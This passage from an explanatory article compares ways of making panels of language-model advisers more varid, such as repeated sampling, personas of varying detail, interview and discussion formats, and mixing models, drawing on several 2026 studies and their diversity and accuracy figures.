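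The same problem affects splits based on other scores. Yao measures how much two sets of answers complement each other by taking the Vendi score of the pooled set and subtracting the weighted average of the two separate scores. The Vendi score tends to rise with the number of answers, so the difference is positive even when both sets have the same source. When Yao split one set of DeepSeek answers at random, the difference was 4.01, and 29% of the opinion clusters in one half had no match in the other. To show that two kinds of adviser complement each other, a study needs to find larger values than a random split like this produces.

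### Equal budgets and equal numbers of answers

A fair comparison gives every option the same number of answers or the same budget. The two methods can produce different results, because one answer from an expensive model may cost as much as several from a cheap one. Whoever pays for the panel will usually care more about the budget, while a reader with limited time will care more about the number and length of the answers.

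Yao's experiment shows that cluster counts can mislead when the numbers of answers differ. When DeepSeek gave one answer for each persona with a full biography, the 20 answers per question produced 139 clusters of opinions. When it continued each answer into a three-round interview, the 60 answers per question produced 530. The mean distance between opinions, which doesn't grow with their number, rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

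Answer length can bias the comparison the other way. Averaged over the seven models, plain answers to one question contained 338 opinions in total, while answers from personas with biographies contained 204. A raw count would therefore favour repeated sampling, while a comparison at equal numbers of opinions would favour personas. A report should give both, because a reader of the plain answers sees more opinions, even if many repeat one another.

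For a fair comparison, a panel of five models should be measured against the best of the five, sampled as many times as the same budget allows. A single answer from one model is too weak a baseline and may make the panel look impressive.

### How much detail a persona needs

Yao's study, from July 2026, is the most systematic comparison of repeated samples with personas. It crossed five levels of persona detail with three formats, on 100 questions and seven models. At the lowest level, the model had no persona and answered each question 20 times, so this was a panel of repeated samples. At the other four levels, it answered once as each of 20 people, with more detail about the same people each time. These are averages over the seven models for separate answers:

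| What the model knew about the person | Mean distance between opinions | Clusters, at equal numbers of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.599 | 75.7 |
| Occupation | 0.659 | 105.3 |
| Also name, age, race, gender and location | 0.652 | 99.4 |
| Also education, income, family, religion and politics | 0.655 | 102.1 |
| Also a life story of about 150 words | 0.672 | 104.9 |

A single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" produced about 82% of the gain in distance and all of the gain in clusters, since full biographies produced no more clusters than occupations did. On Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini, adding a name and basic demographics clearly reduced the distance. Yao suggests that an occupation evokes a wide range of associations, while further attributes may steer the model towards stereotypes or towards staying consistent.

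The occupation's effect varied by model. It produced about half of the total gain in distance on Llama. On Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini, it produced more than the total gain, and full biographies scored lower than occupations. Yao could afford to run GPT-5.4-mini in only 9 of the 19 conditions, so several of the other comparisons rest on six models.

Four cheaper methods did much less. This table shows the average gain in distance over plain repeated sampling:

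| Change to the prompt or settings | Gain in distance |
|---|---|
| "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding" | 0.007 |
| Temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 | 0.002 |
| A sentence saying that respondents vary in age, income, politics and so on | 0.002 |
| One of five personality descriptions | 0.025 |
| One of 20 occupations | 0.064 |

The averages cover six models, except the temperature average, which covers five. The last two rows aren't fully comparable, because there were only five personalities but 20 occupations. Under the formula for pooled diversity, going from five to 20 equally different members raises the between-member part by only about a fifth, so this difference in number probably explains little of the gap between the two rows.

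Yao also had people compare 42 matched pairs of responses without knowing which persona prompt had produced which. In 84 judgements, they rated the occupation-only response broader 38.1% of the time, the one with added demographics broader 28.6%, and the two about the same 32.1%. The difference between the prompts was not statistically significant. If both produced equally broad responses, a gap this large would appear by chance about a third of the time.

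The human check supports the conclusion that basic demographics bring no obvious benefit. The largest gain appeared when occupation personas were compared with no persona, but the human check did not include that comparison, so the evidence for the gain comes only from embeddings. On a question about men who are uncomfortable with assertive women, one persona with a biography mentioned girls who speak up in class and get called bossy. The plain model said that men may see assertiveness as a challenge to their authority. These answers would be fairly far apart in an embedding space, but the first could easily be an example of the second. An analyst claiming that personas add viewpoints should sort a sample of the answers by stance and reason.

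Adding personas seems to increase viewpoint diversity more than describing each one in greater depth. Yao divided the 20 biographies into random groups of five and compared the groups' opinions. Depending on the model, 59% to 82% of the opinion clusters in one group had no match in another.

### Interviews and group discussions

Yao's three formats were separate answers, interviews and the three-round discussions described earlier. In an interview, the model answered as one person and was then asked twice, "What else do you think about this topic?" Like discussions, interviews increased the average distance between opinions.

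Yao concludes that interviews and discussions produce largely different opinions. On average, 79% of the clusters from one format had no match in the other, far above the 29% expected by chance. But that 29% came from comparing two halves of a large set of answers without personas, and smaller sets of more scattered opinions leave more clusters unmatched by chance.

Another of Yao's comparisons gives a better idea of how many clusters could go unmatched by chance. It used two sets of discussions among the same five people, one with their life stories and one without. Across the six models used in both comparisons, 77% of clusters were unmatched between these two sets of discussions, and 82% were unmatched between interviews and discussions. Changing the format may therefore add little more than running the same format again. The best baseline would be two runs of one format with identical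 personas.

Telling the personas to seek disagreement or broader coverage did not raise the distance above that of a neutral discussion, but telling them to agree lowered it.

### Whether answers reveal which model or persona gave them

A panel of separate models could be worth its extra cost if each model has its own characteristic ideas. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) looked for such ideas with a method from anthropology. To find out what people consider part of a topic, researchers ask them to list everything they can think of, then look at which items appear often and early.

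Wigler and Tsfasman asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, for ranked lists of 25 responses to the 100 Infinity-Chat queries. They repeated each request at several temperatures, extracted the items with a language model and clustered their embeddings into concepts. They then calculated the salience of each concept:

S = (1/N) Σ (L − R + 1)/L, summed over the lists that contain it

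N is the number of lists, L is the length of a list and R is the concept's rank in it. A concept that comes first in every list has a salience of 1. If an adviser put E 20th in every list of 25, its salience would be 6/25 = 0.24. That adviser might never mention E in an ordinary short answer, but the lists would show that it can.

Lists also help to distinguish narrow questions from wide ones. Wigler and Tsfasman call a question wide if the models' lists contain many concepts and overlap little. Their score is

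width = ln(1 + C) × (1 − min(R, 0.35)/0.35)

where C is the number of concepts and R is now the average overlap between two models' lists. The overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of each list. Requests to paraphrase a sentence were among the narrowest, and the meaning of life was among the widest. Metaphors for time were also wide, although a single answer nearly always compares time to a river. The models overlapped more than chance would predict on 93 of the 100 queries, but agreement on a narrow question is much less worrying than agreement on a wide one.

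Some agreement comes from the wording of the question. Wigler and Tsfasman call this prompt echo and measure it as the share of concepts whose embeddings are very close to a term in the question. They asked models to describe themselves, once with a list of suggestive terms and once without. Removing the list cut the share of echoes from 78.3% to 4.4% and raised the overlap from 1.10 to 2.27 times the chance level.

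Removing cue words from six Infinity-Chat queries made the responses echo the prompt less every time, but agreement between models fell on three queries and rose on the other three. An analyst therefore can't assume that neutral wording will make a panel look more varied. A prompt about future people that mentions cost, uncertainty and fairness is worth repeating without those words to see whether the advisers raise these topics unprompted.

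The researchers also gave each model five long personality profiles, which produced 4,500 sets of concepts, one for each combination of query, model and profile. A simple classifier then predicted which model or profile each set came from by comparing it with the average for each model or profile.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model, out of nine | 0.877 | 0.11 for guessing |
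| The persona, out of five, across all models | 0.101 | 0.024 with shuffled persona labels |
| The persona, with the model already fixed | 0.323 | 0.20 for guessing |

The answers did carry a faint trace of the persona. The accuracy of 0.101 is lower than guessing among five personas would give, but it was only 0.024 when the researchers shuffled the persona labels within each model. Large differences between models mostly hid the trace. It was easier to detect with the model held fixed, and it didn't consist only of phrases repeated from the profiles. After the researchers removed the concepts closest to the profile text, accuracy was still 0.284 under the strictest rule.

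These results show that models list recognisably different concepts. They don't show that the models hold different viewpoints. Three imaginary pairs of advisers illustrate the gap:

| The two advisers | Could a classifier tell them apart? | Positions heard over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both always support A, but one always mentions sea walls and the other pandemics | Yes | 1 |
| Each gives A, B, C, D and E equally often | No | 5 |
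| One always supports A and the other always supports E | Yes | 2 |

High accuracy means the differences between advisers are large and consistent compared with the variation within each one. These differences could be in examples, topics or values. Wigler and Tsfasman treat diversity of provider and diversity of thought as separate properties, and advise checking which concepts each model adds.

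The personas left only a weak trace in the answers, but this doesn't contradict Yao's finding that personas make one model's answers more varied. Wigler and Tsfasman asked for 25 items at a time, and a persona may change which idea a model puts first without changing much of the full list. Their profiles also described personalities rather than positions, and a persona told to defend E might be very easy to recognise from its answers.

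Giving every model the same persona can make a panel less varied. This table shows the average overlap between the models' lists:

| Width of the question | Queries | No persona | Same persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 13 | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| High | 28 | 0.057 | 0.104 |
| Middle | 35 | 0.135 | 0.163 |
| Low | 24 | 0.239 | 0.223 |

Some of the rise in the top rows may be an artefact, because questions counted as wide partly due to their low overlap without a persona. Even so, the overlap on the widest questions more than tripled. Someone who combines personas with separate models should give each model a different persona.

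### Shared mistakes within and across model families

The best evidence that separate models make different mistakes comes from *SynthAVE*, the study of 21 judges that labelled products for online shops. The judges were seven models from different companies, each with three prompts. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. Kohli found similar correlations, from 0.33 to 0.39, between different models in a study of nine other judges.

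With five members, a correlation of 0.53 gives about 1.6 effective votes and a correlation of 0.34 gives about 2.1. Separate models are better by only about half a vote. Even an unlimited number of members would give no more than 1.9 effective votes at the higher correlation and 2.9 at the lower one.

The study also compared panels of equal size by how often their majority label was correct:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy |
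|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |

With three judges, using different models added 1.9 percentage points over using different prompts. The choice of model mattered more, since panels of one model with three prompts ranged from 81.0% to 92.9% depending on the model. The best of these beat the average panel of three models. A user who knows which model is most accurate on a type of question may therefore gain little by adding weaker ones.

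All these accuracy figures are probably a little too high. The researchers accepted 89% of the labels without individual human review because most of the 21 judges agreed with them, so the judges partly determined the answers they were scored against. More importantly, the three prompts were different instructions for checking a product description, and only one gave the model a role, so the study did not test 20 personas with different lives. Still, if a model has learned the wrong figure for the cost of a sea wall, its teacher persona and its farmer persona would probably both repeat it.

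### Separating the effect of personas from the effect of mixing models

Many panels add personas and models at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which helped. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues separated the two for creative tasks. In one task, the AI proposed a hypothesis about why the stars were disappearing one by one. In another, it wrote a short story containing the words "stamp", "letter" and "send".

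They compared three sets of answers, using samples of equal size. One came from a Qwen model without personas, one from the same model with personas, and one from Qwen and four other models, all with personas. The gains below are for answers written entirely by AI and are given as a share of the diversity of answers from people working alone.

| Step | Hypotheses | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Give personas to the single model | 0.238 | 0.311 |
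| Then add four more models | 0.200 | 0.151 |
| Both steps | 0.438 | 0.462 |

Personas account for more of the gain in both tasks, but the experiment had no set from five models without personas. The credit therefore depends on the order of the steps, as an adviser's gain in coverage does. Imagine that four panels covered these positions on the question about future people:

| | One model | Five models |
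|---|---|---|
| No personas | A | A, B, C |
| Personas | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

Adding personas first yields three new positions, and the extra models then add none. If the models come first, they add two positions and the personas add one. Without the top-right panel, which has separate models but no personas, a researcher could report only that models add nothing. Anyone comparing the two methods should therefore test all four combinations.

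Human judgments on a related set of hypotheses suggest that the gain from combining different models with personas is real. Three annotators, who did not know the source of the answers, grouped batches of 20 by whether they expressed much the same hypothesis. On average, they found 7.50 groups in answers from people, 1.83 in answers from GPT-5.4 alone, and 7.17 in answers from ten open models with personas. The distance measure used in the table ranked the batches much as the annotators did, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.39 for a count of distinct word pairs.

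These tasks rewarded surprising answers, and the prompts called for them. People may act on moral advice, so it has to be defensible, and a persona that produces a strange position may add nothing useful. The gain also shrank when participants wrote the final answer from the AI's ideas. In that case, personas and extra models together changed diversity by −0.020 for hypotheses and 0.076 for stories. People who use a panel's answers only as a starting point may likewise add more variety themselves than a better panel would.

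### The case for personas

Personas are almost as easy to use as repeated samples, since each one needs only an extra sentence. They also let the user target a missing position. If a reference set shows that the panel has missed E, the user can ask one adviser to answer as a resident of a flood plain who thinks that the people who bear the costs should decide. Adding another model doesn't give the user this control, because the new model may support A like the rest.

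Choosing the personas as a set may also help. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, tested several ways of doing this with a single Gemma model. They either picked personas from an existing pool or generated new ones, and measured how far apart the descriptions were. Sets with more widely separated personas tended to produce more varied answers. When the model had to think of unusual uses for objects, the most widely separated set raised response diversity by 78.8% over a prompt without personas, and 98.5% of the answers were still valid.

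But the personas that differ most from each other represent the other candidates poorly. Moon and colleagues also measured the share of candidate personas that had a similar persona in the chosen set.

| How the set was chosen | Smallest distance between two personas | Share of candidates with a similar persona in the set |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.67 | 58.9% |
| To represent as many candidates as possible | 10.52 | 90.1% |
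| To be far apart | 20.98 | 0.5% |
| By generating new, isolated personas | 24.42 | 0.2% |

A user looking for an overlooked idea might try the sets in the last two rows. Someone who wants to hear the main positions in a population would do better with the set in the second row, even though it would score lower on diversity than a random set.

The main weakness of personas is that they share one model's knowledge and mistakes. If nobody thinks of the person on the flood plain, 20 personas can omit E just as easily as 20 repeated samples. When a persona does defend E, someone who holds E should check the argument, because a model can badly exaggerate a group's views, as Durmus and colleagues found with their Russian prompts.

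### The case for separate models

Separate models are better for checking facts and reasoning because their mistakes overlap less than those of one model given several prompts. They may also cover more viewpoints. In OvertonBench, eight models together covered 69% of viewpoints, compared with 39% for an average model. But this compares eight answers with one, and a fair comparison would use eight answers from the best model. For metaphors about time and other topics, differences between models accounted for slightly under half of the pooled variation, so most of the variation was within individual models.

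Models from different companies may still have had similar training. Users usually can't inspect the training data, so they have to infer the overlap from the models' answers. The most direct way is to compare the models' mistakes on questions with known answers, since Kim and colleagues found models from apparently unconnected companies that nearly always chose the same wrong answer.

### Combining them on one budget

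For a moral question that also depends on facts, a mixed panel makes sense. With 20 answers to spend, the user could proceed as follows:

1. Ask four models the plain question twice each. These eight answers give a rough estimate of W and B and show which facts the models disagree about.
2. Give each model two different occupations, without repeating an occupation across models. This uses another eight answers.
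3. Compare the 16 answers with a list of positions written by people, and aim the last four at positions or considerations that are missing.

A user with many questions can use a few of them to compare this plan with repeated samples from the best model and with personas for that model, spending the same amount on each option. If the mixed panel covers no more positions and catches no more errors than a simpler one, the simpler panel is enough.

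Answers aimed at an assigned position should not be counted as votes. If the user asks two personas to defend E, the panel will contain two answers for E whatever the models would otherwise have said. For the same reason, a seller shouldn't include positions supplied by the tester when reporting how many the panel found. The aimed answers are useful for their arguments, which the user can put to the other advisers.
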